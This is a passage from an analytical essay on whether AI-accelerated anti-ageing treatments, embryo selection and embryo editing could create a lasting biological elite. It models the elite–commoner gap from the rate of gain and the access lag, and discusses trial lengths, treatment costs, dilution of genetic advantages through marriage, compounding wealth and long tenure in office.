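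Three patients are far too few to show that the treatment works, especially because vision test scores vary between visits. Even a complete success would show only that doctors can rejuvenate cells in the eye, which is small and easy to reach with a needle. Treating ageing would mean reaching cells throughout the body. *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean* (Griffin, 2026) describes a possible successor, SL-100, that patients could take as a pill.

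Billionaires such as Jeff Bezos have invested heavily in reprogramming. This partly fits the argument that the rich finance new treatments for everyone else. But the first people to risk the treatment were glaucoma patients, not the investors.

### Cheap old drugs and expensive clinics

Some candidate anti-ageing drugs are already cheap. ISRCTN, a registry of clinical trials, lists a British study of metformin, a common diabetes drug, and the compounds fisetin and spermidine. Healthy older volunteers take one of the three compounds for three weeks. Researchers then count the senescent cells in samples of their body fat. These cells have stopped dividing and can harm nearby cells. The trial has no placebo group and can't show whether anyone will live longer.

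If metformin did slow ageing, ordinary people could get it very soon after elites, because factories already make it for pennies a pill. But finding out whether it does would take a large trial, and no company could expect to recover the cost because any manufacturer can copy an old drug. Governments or charities would probably have to pay for the trial.

Private longevity clinics sell services to people who don't want to wait for such evidence. In 2024 Fountain Life, an American chain, charged about $21,500 a year for its top membership. Prenuvo charged about $2,500 for a full-body MRI scan, and Function Health charged about $500 for a yearly package of more than 100 laboratory tests. Customers mostly paid for these services themselves. There is no good evidence that the services make people live longer, so for now they may add very little to the lifespans of the rich.

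The clinics do offer useful time with an expert. In an interview in *The Ethics of Extending Life* (Congdon, 2026), Jordan Weiss, who studies ageing at New York University, points out that people would need help interpreting their results even if every test were free. Wealthy patients pay for this help, which Weiss says is almost completely absent from ordinary primary care.

### What AI could make cheaper

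Advice is the easiest of these services for AI to provide cheaply. A chatbot can explain a blood test for almost nothing, and can spend longer on it than a family doctor can. AI could also do some of the work of specialists in poor areas that lack them. Shang (2025), in *AI-Driven Disruption*, lists studies in which AI diagnosed skin cancer with 90 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for doctors, and diabetic eye disease with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for doctors.

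However, most of this research takes place in rich countries. Of 159 clinical studies of AI that Shang cites, 74 percent were in high-income countries and about 1 percent in low-income ones. Shang also cites an algorithm for allocating health care that underestimated the needs of Black patients.

People with equal access to advice may also follow it unequally. Good AI advice could therefore widen the gap for some years, as the warnings about cigarettes did, while still helping people in every class.

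AI has already made drug design faster. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that the company takes an average of 13 months to go from starting a project to choosing a candidate drug, which is 17 to 35 months less than the industry's 2.5 to 4 years. Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026) reports that a new American drug often takes 12 to 15 years to go from research to approval, and cites an estimate that AI could shorten the clinical phase by more than 20 percent. If that phase takes seven or eight years, the two savings would total roughly three to four and a half years, so the whole process would still take about 8 to 12 years.

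These savings come before anyone can buy the drug, so elites and commoners both get it sooner and the lag between them stays the same. Faster design therefore mainly raises *g*. Cheaper design shortens *L* only if it leads to lower prices. A company with a patent can charge far more than production costs, as with semaglutide in the United States.

AI could still lower prices by making it easier for rivals to design competing drugs, since competition between similar drugs usually gives insurers more bargaining power. Zasocitinib, for example, acts on the same protein as an older psoriasis drug, Sotyktu. In a direct comparison, it completely cleared the skin of 35 percent of patients, against 14 percent for Sotyktu. But some analysts think zasocitinib could eventually earn $5 billion a year, so they don't expect it to sell for close to what it costs to make.

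### Why trials will still take years

In a 2026 interview, Amodei speculated that better drugs might shorten clinical trials to about a year. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Even if a drug is almost certain to work, researchers still have to recruit patients, treat them and wait for the results.

Teslo's example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. Tests on rats predict human results so well that 84 percent of large final trials of osteoporosis drugs succeed, compared with about 58 percent for all diseases. Yet only two such drugs are in late-stage development. Fractures are rare, so a trial typically has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion. Companies lost interest because proving a benefit was too expensive.

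Ageing would be an even harder case, because a drug that would greatly extend people's lives might prevent few deaths in the first five years. Suppose a drug halves the speed of ageing in people who start taking it at 65. After five years, they would be biologically two and a half years younger than other people their age. If the risk of dying doubles every eight years and is 5 percent a year at age 80, about 7.3 percent of them would have died, compared with 8.2 percent of the others. A trial would need roughly 30,000 people to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

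In a June 2026 essay, Amodei argues that AI will produce treatments with larger effects, which need smaller trials. This is reasonable for some drugs. A drug that immediately halved the risk of death in the same group would need a trial of only about 1,100 people. A treatment that reversed existing damage might work this quickly, but one that only slowed further damage would not.

The alternative is to measure a surrogate endpoint, something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. An ageing clock could become one, but only if people whose clocks improve also live longer or stay healthier. AI can help by searching large datasets for better markers, though agreement on which ones to accept may come slowly. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to have bone density qualified as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials, and blames the delay on scattered data, weak funding and a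 slow official process rather than a lack of scientific ability.

A treatment judged by a misleading endpoint could harm the elite first, as hormone replacement therapy did. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that the FDA should reward AI tools that produce better evidence but not accept a model's prediction as proof that a drug helps patients. This is sensible because millions of healthy people might take an ageing treatment for decades, and even a rare side effect would then harm many of them.

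Long trials also influence which treatments companies try to develop. Regulators usually accept quick surrogate endpoints for blood cancers, and Teslo cites a 2015 study that found these cancers attracted 112 percent more private research money than solid tumours. AI may therefore speed up progress against cancer years before it does much for ageing.

### Three scenarios for the gap

The table combines different values of *g* and *L*. All the numbers are invented, but a gain of 0.2 years annually is close to the recent rate in the healthiest countries.

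| Scenario | Elite's yearly gain (*g*) | Lag (*L*) | Eventual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 years | 30 years | 6 years |
| Faster discovery, same lag | 0.5 years | 30 years | 15 years |
| Faster discovery, shorter lag | 0.5 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| A year of life gained every year | 1 year | 10 years | 10 years |

If AI speeds up discovery and the lag stays at 30 years, the gap widens by 0.3 years annually and reaches 15 years after three decades. During those decades, commoners' life expectancy rises no faster than before, because they are still receiving treatments from before the speed-up. Many people would reasonably conclude that a permanent elite had formed. After the three decades, commoners' life expectancy also begins to rise by half a year annually, and the gap stops growing.

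If *g* rises to 0.5, the lag also has to fall below 12 years for the gap to end up smaller than at the start. Even then, the gap could widen first. Suppose the lag falls steadily from 30 to 10 years over two decades. Commoners at first gain 0.4 years annually, twice their old rate but still less than the elite's 0.5, so the gap grows from 6 years to 7.5 by year 15. Commoners then start to receive the treatments that AI produced and gain one year annually, which cuts the gap to 5 years by year 20. Researchers measuring the gap in year 15 would find it wider than at the start, even though access was improving quickly.

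Gaining a year of life expectancy every year (a *g* of 1) would be unprecedented for a long-lived population, and about twice as fast as the rise in England and Wales in the early twentieth century. In 2024 Amodei forecast that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. If life expectancy kept pace with a tenfold speed-up, *g* would rise from 0.2 to 2. That is unlikely so soon, at least for slow-acting treatments, because of how long trials take. Shang's most extreme scenario for pension funds and insurers is a 20-year rise in life expectancy, which would mean a *g* of 1 if it took two decades.

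### People who die while they wait

In the last scenario, each year of progress cancels a year of ageing. If a person's risk of dying normally doubles every eight years, it rises by about 9 percent a year. Progress that cuts the risk at every age by about 8 percent a year would offset this rise, and life expectancy would increase by a year annually. Someone who starts benefiting at 80, with a 5 percent risk of dying each year, would keep that risk and live another 20 years on average, instead of about 10. Someone who starts at 60, with a risk of about 0.9 percent, would live more than another century on average if progress continued.

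The next table compares elites who benefit immediately with commoners who have to wait, assuming that nothing else lowers commoners' risk in the meantime.

| Age at the start | Elite who die within 10 years | Commoners who die within 10 years | Elite who die within 20 years | Commoners who die within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8% | 13% | 16% | 38% |
| 70 | 19% | 28% | 34% | 68% |
| 80 | 39% | 55% | 63% | 93% |

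Among 70-year-olds, a 10-year lag causes about 9 extra deaths per 100 people, and a 20-year lag causes about 33. The longer lag more than triples the extra deaths but only doubles the eventual gap, from 10 to 20 years.

The gap also doesn't measure how much each of these people loses. Once everyone is benefiting, a 10-year gap means that commoners have the prospects the elite had 10 years earlier, and those prospects improve every year. This is unfair but tolerable, whereas a 60-year-old who dies during the wait may lose a century of life, which no later improvement can make up for. A government facing such rapid progress should therefore care more about how soon people can start treatment than about the eventual gap.

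People who survive the wait for treatment can still be harmed by it. Someone who starts at 70 has more than twice the yearly risk of dying of someone who starts at 60, and progress at this rate would only hold that risk steady. Treatments that reversed ageing could let late starters catch up. But they would also prevent more deaths among people who had them, so the delay would be responsible for a larger share of the deaths among people who didn't.

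### A pill, a cell therapy and a bespoke gene therapy

How long the lag lasts will depend heavily on the form of the treatment. The table shows what it would cost to treat 20 million older people for 40 years. The pill's price is the lowest current price of a year's HIV treatment, and the gene therapy's is the US list price of Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease. The cell therapy's price is invented.

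| Treatment | Price | Average yearly cost per person | Average yearly cost for 20 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily pill | $35 a year | $35 | $0.7 billion |
| Cell therapy repeated every five years | $50,000 each time | $10,000 | $200 billion |
| Bespoke gene therapy, given once | $2.2 million | $55,000 | $1.1 trillion |

AI would help most if the treatment were a pill, because the hard part is finding the right molecule, which factories can then make in bulk. Patents would probably do the most to delay wider access. The rich might get the pill ten or fifteen years before everyone else, but the gap might be much shorter if a government or insurer paid for everyone. Governments and insurers would have a strong financial reason to pay if the pill prevented expensive diseases.

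A cell therapy repeated every five years would need trained staff and clinic time for every patient at each round. AI could help to schedule treatments and check the quality of the cells, but a health service would still have to pay for each round. People could also lose access after starting treatment, as some HIV patients did when donors cut their funding. Of the three, this therapy could most easily create a lasting gap, because people who could afford every round would keep getting further ahead of those who missed some.

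Casgevy, a gene therapy made individually for each patient, uses the same edit every time, so AI can't cut its cost by designing each treatment. To make it affordable, AI would have to automate much of the laboratory work and hospital care that each patient needs, which is harder than designing a molecule.

ER-100 is a gene therapy given as a single injection. Unlike bespoke gene therapies, it is the same for every patient, so a manufacturer could make many doses at once. If reprogramming ever works throughout the body, its price will depend a lot on whether the treatment can stay that simple.

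### Proposals to speed up access

Most current proposals aim to get treatments approved sooner. Amodei says drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory process, and warns that a flood of AI-designed drugs will "jam or overload" it. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI simulations in place of some tests, and to develop surrogate endpoints for ageing. OpenAI has also lobbied for changes, arguing that the cost of developing a drug roughly doubles every nine years. OpenAI and Amodei's company, Anthropic, would both profit if drug developers used more AI, though that doesn't make their criticisms wrong.

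Teslo favours a system like Australia's, where most early trials can start once an ethics committee has approved them and the regulator has been notified. People in the industry told Teslo that Australian sites can begin treating patients in about half the time American sites take. The FDA has shown some interest in reform, asking in spring 2026 for comments on using AI in early trials and on finding new uses for existing drugs, according to Delaney (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce.

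These reforms would bring treatments to the first patients sooner but do little to shorten the lag for everyone else. One exception is Amodei's suggestion that democracies coordinate their drug approvals, which could help patients in countries where companies now apply late or not at all, though approval still wouldn't oblige anyone to pay for the treatments. Jankowski (2025), in *Amodei skipped the deployment timeline*, similarly objects to Amodei's forecast, arguing that AI may speed up the science without shortening the time it takes to put it into use.

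Congdon's article focuses on access, and she calls for fairer prices, laws that guarantee access, trials that include poorer people, and preventive treatment of ageing in public health systems. These are reasonable aims, but she doesn't specify who would pay or how much. Lenacapavir, the HIV injection, reached Africa quickly. A government that wanted a treatment of ageing to spread as fast could negotiate the price and set aside the money while the final trial was still running.

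## Whether a biological advantage could be inherited or compound

Each generation of a rich family would have to buy its own anti-ageing drugs. The family's lead could last longer if parents gave their children a genetic advantage, or if long-lived people used their extra years to build up wealth and power. Companies already sell a weak form of genetic advantage, which provides some evidence of how large such an advantage might be.

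### Choosing between embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. Clinics have long tested embryos for single-gene diseases such as cystic fibrosis, but most traits depend on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. A polygenic score adds up these effects to predict, for example, a person's height or risk of heart disease. Parents can use these scores to choose between their embryos.

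According to WAER (2026), Orchid calculates only health risks for embryos, while Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* reports that Nucleus Genomics offers predictions about intelligence and tests for about 2,000 hereditary diseases. Prices reach $50,000, according to Small's *Parents Are Paying $50,000 to Pick Their Babies’ Eye Color and IQ* (2026). Only parents who use IVF can choose among embryos this way, and IVF accounted for 2.6 percent of American births in 2023, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026).

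In September 2026, Nucleus estimated that the highest-scoring of ten embryos would have an IQ 7.2 points above the average of the ten and 14.3 points above the lowest-scoring one. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* points out that the expected benefit is 7.2 points, since parents who didn't select would get an average embryo rather than the lowest-scoring one.

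The estimate is easy to check. IQ has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 points. Nucleus's score explains about 19 percent of the variation in intelligence, so its correlation with intelligence is about 0.44, the square root of 0.19. Predicted IQ therefore has a standard deviation of 15 × 0.44, or about 6.5 points, among unrelated people. Embryos from the same couple have half as much genetic variance, which reduces the standard deviation to about 4.6 points. The highest predicted IQ among ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 7 points (4.6 × 1.54).

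The gain grows slowly with the number of embryos. The best of five would be about 5.4 points above average, and the best of a thousand only about 15. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos* reports that Herasight hopes for a technique that makes eggs or sperm from other cells, which could greatly increase the number of embryos. For now, ten healthy embryos is an optimistic assumption for most patients.

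Other estimates are mostly similar or lower. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that Herasight claims 6 to 9 IQ points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the ceiling at about 6 points for ten embryos, assuming the best possible score would explain 14 percent of the variation. That ceiling now looks slightly low, perhaps because it relied on short, noisy intelligence tests. *Want a tall, smart child?*, from the University of Melbourne, predicts "perhaps a few IQ points" and 1 to 3 centimetres of height.

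*Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) found that a polygenic score kept most of its predictive power when comparing siblings in 4,642 pairs. This weakens the objection that such scores may partly measure the advantages of growing up in an educated family, which embryos of the same couple would share. But the score is part of a commercial product, and the researchers kept the exact formula secret.

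Parents also can't be sure that the chosen embryo will lead to a birth. *PEStimate*, a free calculator of disease risk, accounts for this, and its makers found that earlier models had overestimated the benefits. Failed transfers also reduce the expected gain in IQ. If each transfer has a 50 percent chance of success and parents try the embryos in order from the highest score, the average gain from ten embryos falls from 7.2 points to about 5.

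No company has followed selected children into adulthood, so all of these gains are estimates from models. In September 2026 an American advertising watchdog found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult, and recommended that it change or drop some of its claims. Nucleus said it would appeal.

The expected gain in length of life is also small. A copy of the *Trait-Based* post on a wiki page titled *breast cancer* reports that Herasight promises most people one to four extra years of healthy life. In the post's own test of Herasight's longevity index on twenty embryos, the healthiest gained 1.66 years. That is less than a sixth of the recent gap in life expectancy between the richest and poorest 1 percent of Swedish men, though the two measures differ slightly.

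The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the main professional body for US fertility doctors, concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening was not ready for clinical use (ASRM, 2025). Its *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) also rejects screening for nonmedical traits. Despite this professional guidance, companies can still legally sell the service in the United States. The company Nucleus Genomics limits its services in Britain and India, where selecting embryos for certain characteristics is illegal, according to an online encyclopedia entry (*Nucleus Genomics*).

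### Editing embryos

Selection is limited to the genes the parents already have, whereas editing could add new ones. The New York Times (2026) reported in June that researchers led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University had edited human embryos with base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. They altered a gene that affects cholesterol and another that controls the fetal form of haemoglobin, sometimes both in the same embryo. They found none of the extensive damage that an older method had caused in 2020.

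But the edits often missed some of an embryo's cells. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* adds that the embryos stopped developing when the researchers delivered the editor as RNA instead of protein. Clinics can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so they might not notice a wrong edit in the others.

Egli thinks researchers could combine three to five edits in one embryo. That is too few to change intelligence much. If each edit raised IQ by half a point, five would add 2.5 points, less than the gain from choosing among ten embryos. Editors would also have to know which variants cause a difference, as *From Genotype to Phenotype* (2021) points out, whereas a polygenic score can use variants that are inherited together with the causal ones. A few edits could do more for health, because some single genes have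 large effects on disease. But ordinary drugs can already lower cholesterol in people without the edits.

Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo remains illegal in the United States. For about a decade, Congress has attached a clause to its yearly spending bills that stops the FDA from considering such trials. A start-up called Preventive has considered working abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported in September that another start-up, Origin Genomics, was still testing its method on cells. Origin's founder has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way around the federal ban, according to *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* by the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group.

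Estimates of when embryo editing will be ready vary widely. At a 2025 conference in Berkeley, the biologist Max Berry suggested that a well-funded group could implant edited embryos abroad within one or two years. Three gene therapy organisations estimated that understanding the risks alone would take much more than a decade.

Editing may eventually be cheap enough for many middle-class families already paying for IVF to afford. Preventive's founder has suggested that it could cost $2,000 to $5,000 per IVF cycle, according to KQED, though he has a commercial reason for optimism and the price would not include years of research.

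Medical demand may be too small to bring the technology into ordinary health care. Most couples at risk of passing on a single-gene disease can test their embryos and choose a healthy one. Undark cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than a dozen American births a year are to parents who were almost certain to pass on one of 19 such diseases to every embryo. Berry concluded that the technology's real use was enhancement. If he is right, public insurers would have little medical reason to pay for it, and it could remain something families buy themselves.

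### How marriage dilutes a genetic lead

Children get half of their genes from each parent. If someone with a genetic advantage marries a person without one, their children have half the advantage on average. If their descendants also marry people without it, the grandchildren have a quarter and the great-grandchildren an eighth. An advantage of 5 IQ points would shrink to about 0.6 points after three generations of such marriages, or roughly 90 years.

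If members of the group marry only each other, both parents have the lead and their children's average lead doesn't shrink. The next table compares one round of selection with ten rounds, one per generation. It assumes that each round adds 5 points and that outsiders never select.

| Share of the group's couples with one outsider | Lead three generations after a single round | Lead after ten rounds |
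|---|---|---|
| None | 5 points | 50 points |
| Half | 2.1 points | 19 points |
| All | 0.6 points | 10 points |

Families who bought selection once could therefore form a lasting genetic class only if their descendants almost never married outsiders. Selecting in every generation would produce a larger advantage, but marriage to outsiders would still limit it. If every member married an outsider, the lead would level off at 10 points, because each generation would lose half of its parents' lead and then gain 5 points from selection.

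The 50-point figure is an extrapolation over about 300 years, and polygenic scores might become less accurate for combinations of genes that nobody has had before. But useful genetic variation may not run out soon. *From Genotype to Phenotype* describes a breeding experiment in which maize has kept changing after more than 100 generations of selection for oil content. The paper also warns of "inequality of a kind never before experienced in human history".

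The gap would be much smaller if commoners also began selecting. If both groups gained 5 points per generation and commoners started one generation later, the elite would stay only 5 points ahead, even if it never married out. As with treatments that lengthen life, the gap is *g* × *L*, here the gain per generation times the lag in generations.

An edit to a single gene spreads less evenly. Suppose someone has two copies of an edited gene and all their descendants marry people without it. Every child gets one copy, as do about half of the grandchildren and a quarter of the great-grandchildren. The average benefit among the great-grandchildren still falls to an eighth of the original, but by chance some keep half of the original effect while most get nothing.

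Marriage within a group also affects people who never use the technology. *A high-dimensional perspective of assortative mating* (2026) explains that genetic variance increases over generations when people marry others with similar traits. Parents with helpful variants are then more likely to have children who inherit them from both sides. People already tend to marry partners with similar education, so an enhanced group would probably marry within itself to some extent even without a rule requiring it.

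### How aristocrats married

Aristocrats had strong reasons to marry each other, and some faced formal penalties if they didn't. Many German princely families required a spouse of equal birth. When the Austrian heir Franz Ferdinand married Sophie Chotek in 1900, he had to give up their children's right to the throne because her noble family didn't rank high enough.

Britain's aristocracy was less closed. Usually only the eldest son inherited the title and most of the land, so many younger children married into untitled but often rich families. Money could also make up for low birth. In 1895 the Duke of Marlborough married Consuelo Vanderbilt, an American railway heiress, whose fortune helped maintain his palace.

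Keeping marriages within the British elite took organisation. In *Assortative Matching at the Top of the Distribution* (2022), the economist Marc Goñi studied the London Season, a yearly series of balls and parties where young aristocrats met. Queen Victoria's mourning interrupted the Season from 1861 to 1863. Goñi found that the interruption increased marriages between peers' families and commoners by 40 percent. Many aristocrats were evidently willing to marry commoners when they had fewer chances to meet each other.

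Marrying only within a very small group also leads to inbreeding, which can harm descendants' health and fertility. The Spanish Habsburgs repeatedly married close relatives, and their line ended in 1700 with the death of Charles II, who was disabled and childless. A modern elite of several million people could avoid inbreeding but would find it harder to police its members' marriages.

A future elite seems more likely to follow the British pattern than the German one, because people in most rich countries choose their own partners and a court can't take away the genes a child inherits. Successful outsiders would still be attractive partners, as Vanderbilt was. A genetic lead would then fade over a few generations unless families kept buying it. Silver's scenario would require far stricter marriage customs than the British aristocracy had.

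### Thirty more years of investment returns

Wealth compounds much faster than genetic advantages do. A fortune left untouched for 30 years, earning 4 percent a year above inflation, grows by a factor of 1.04^30, or about 3.2. An owner who died at 110 instead of 80 could therefore leave about £3.2 million for every £1 million they had at 80.

Most people with a fortune spend some of it. The table shows how much of each £1 million remains after 30 years. In the last row, the owner dies at the start, the estate pays 40 percent inheritance tax, and two heirs divide the rest and invest it.

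| What happens to the fortune | Value after 30 years |
|---|---|
| Untouched at 4 percent | £3.2 million |
| Tax takes a quarter of the return | £2.4 million |
| The same tax, and the owner spends 2 percent of the fortune a year | £1.35 million |
| The owner dies, and two heirs share the taxed estate | £0.97 million each |

Modest taxes and spending remove most of the growth. But the last row shows that a longer life can concentrate wealth without creating any. The estate avoids inheritance tax for 30 years, and one person owns what two would have shared. The longer life doesn't explain the 3.2-fold growth, because the heirs' money would also have grown at 4 percent.

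Families may get this benefit only once. If people have children at 30 and die at 80, they inherit at 50 and hold the money for 30 years. If everyone lives to 110 and still has children at 30, they inherit at 80 and still hold the money for 30 years. After the first delay, tax and division reduce the fortune as often as before. In the table's example, each heir ends up with roughly what the parent had.

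Wealth would become much more concentrated if people also had children later. With 60 years between generations, an untouched fortune would grow 10.5 times between inheritances. After the same tax and division, each of the two heirs would have about 3.2 times the original fortune. With 30 years between generations, two rounds of tax and division over the same period would leave each heir with slightly less than the original fortune. Frozen eggs and better fertility treatment could therefore help dynasties build up wealth more than longer life alone would.

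Longer lives would also make inherited wealth less of an advantage in one respect. Heirs who inherited at 80 would spend their careers without the money, unless their parents gave them some earlier. The largest fortunes would belong to very old people, and the main wealth divide might be between older and younger members of the same families.

People with few savings would gain less from the extra time. At a 4 percent return, a retirement income of £30,000 a year costs about £520,000 for 30 years and £680,000 for 60. A wealthy person could easily find the extra £160,000. Someone who lives on wages would have to keep working or rely on a pension system designed for shorter lives. Investment returns could also fall below 4 percent if long-lived people saved much more.

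### Thirty more years in office

Power can also accumulate, since people in office appoint allies and make others depend on them. How much a longer life would extend their time in office depends on how often they die in office. Suppose a chief executive has a 10 percent chance each year of losing the job and a 1 percent chance of dying. The average remaining time in the job is 1 ÷ 0.11, or about 9 years. Removing the risk of death would raise it only to 10 years. If a dictator had a 4 percent chance each year of being overthrown and a 4 percent chance of dying, removing the risk of death would double the average from 12.5 years to 25.

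Judges with lifetime appointments are more like the dictator in this example. The US Supreme Court has nine members. If each serves from 50 to 80, a seat opens about every three years and four months, and a president appoints on average 1.2 judges in a four-year term. If they instead serve until 110, the average falls to 0.6. A president who happened to fill several seats could influence the law for 60 years.

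Taxes and division among heirs gradually reduce a fortune, but a fixed term ends an official's power on a known date, however healthy the official is. Most democracies limit the terms of some offices. The risk that healthier leaders will stay in power longer is greatest where leaders would have to limit their own tenure, as in dictatorships and many family companies. Since few officials can leave their posts to their children, long tenure is more likely to make an elite older than to make it hereditary.

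### Sparrow's argument about outdated children

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Yesterday's Child* (2019) that genetic enhancements could go out of date as phones do. If the technology keeps improving, children enhanced this year will be less capable than those enhanced next year, and they will not be able to replace the genes they were born with. An enhanced graduate might soon compete for work with slightly younger people who had better enhancements. Sparrow worries that people would come to see themselves as obsolete products.

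Embryo selection could cause this on a small scale. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* reported that the best published scores at the time explained 4.9 percent of the variation in IQ, which implies a gain of about 3.6 points when choosing from ten embryos. Nucleus's figure of 19 percent implies a gain of about 7 points. If the two figures are comparable, a child whose parents used the older score would be about 3.5 points behind a similar child whose parents used the newer one. Most employers would not notice this difference, so Sparrow's argument depends on much more powerful technology than companies sell today.

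Rapid obsolescence would weaken a hereditary class only if newcomers could buy the whole advantage at once. A poorer family that waited 20 years might then get a better enhancement than the first buyers had, for less money. But selection builds on the parents' own genes, so a family that had selected for three generations could be 15 points ahead, while a newcomer using the latest score would gain only about 5 to 7. Editing could let newcomers catch up in one generation, but only if doctors could safely change far more than the five variants Egli mentions.

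Faster obsolescence would create other inequalities. A younger sibling might be noticeably more capable than an older one, and a person's year of birth could matter more than their family. Parents might delay having children to wait for better enhancements. If people also lived much longer, someone could spend 80 years competing with better-enhanced younger people. Older people might use their wealth and positions to protect themselves, which would set them against a more capable younger generation.

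### Advantages that disappear when everyone has them

Height is mostly a positional advantage. Being 3 centimetres taller than other people may help someone in sport or dating, but if everyone grew by 3 centimetres, nobody would gain an advantage.

University places are positional too. Martschenko and Trejo (2026) quote Stephen Hsu, a co-founder of the testing company Genomic Prediction, on the appeal of a tool that triples a child's chance of getting into the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A modest rise in average IQ can have an effect of about that size on the share of people with very high scores. About 2.3 percent of people have an IQ above 130, but about 6 percent would in a group whose average was 7 points higher. MIT has a limited number of places, though, so if every applicant's parents had used the tool, the average applicant's chance would not change.

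Such a lead would matter much less for society as a whole. If an elite of 1 percent had a 5-point lead, it would make up only about 2 percent of people with an IQ above 130. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, is right that some families already buy a possible genetic advantage, but an advantage of this size could not give them a monopoly on talent.

Positional benefits can also push reluctant parents into buying embryo editing. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that parents may use it out of obligation rather than desire. Once enough other parents have paid, refusing could put a child at a disadvantage, even though nobody gains rank if everyone pays. But the benefits of intelligence are only partly positional. A more intelligent population might make more discoveries or govern itself better, and those benefits would not cancel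 out.

A longer healthy life keeps most of its value when everyone has it, so people who had a treatment that extended healthy life would have less reason to keep it from others than people who had paid for an advantage in intelligence. They might still object to sharing it because of the cost of pensions or a longer wait for promotion. People would also compete for some of the things they want in their extra years, such as senior jobs and houses by the sea, because the supply is limited.
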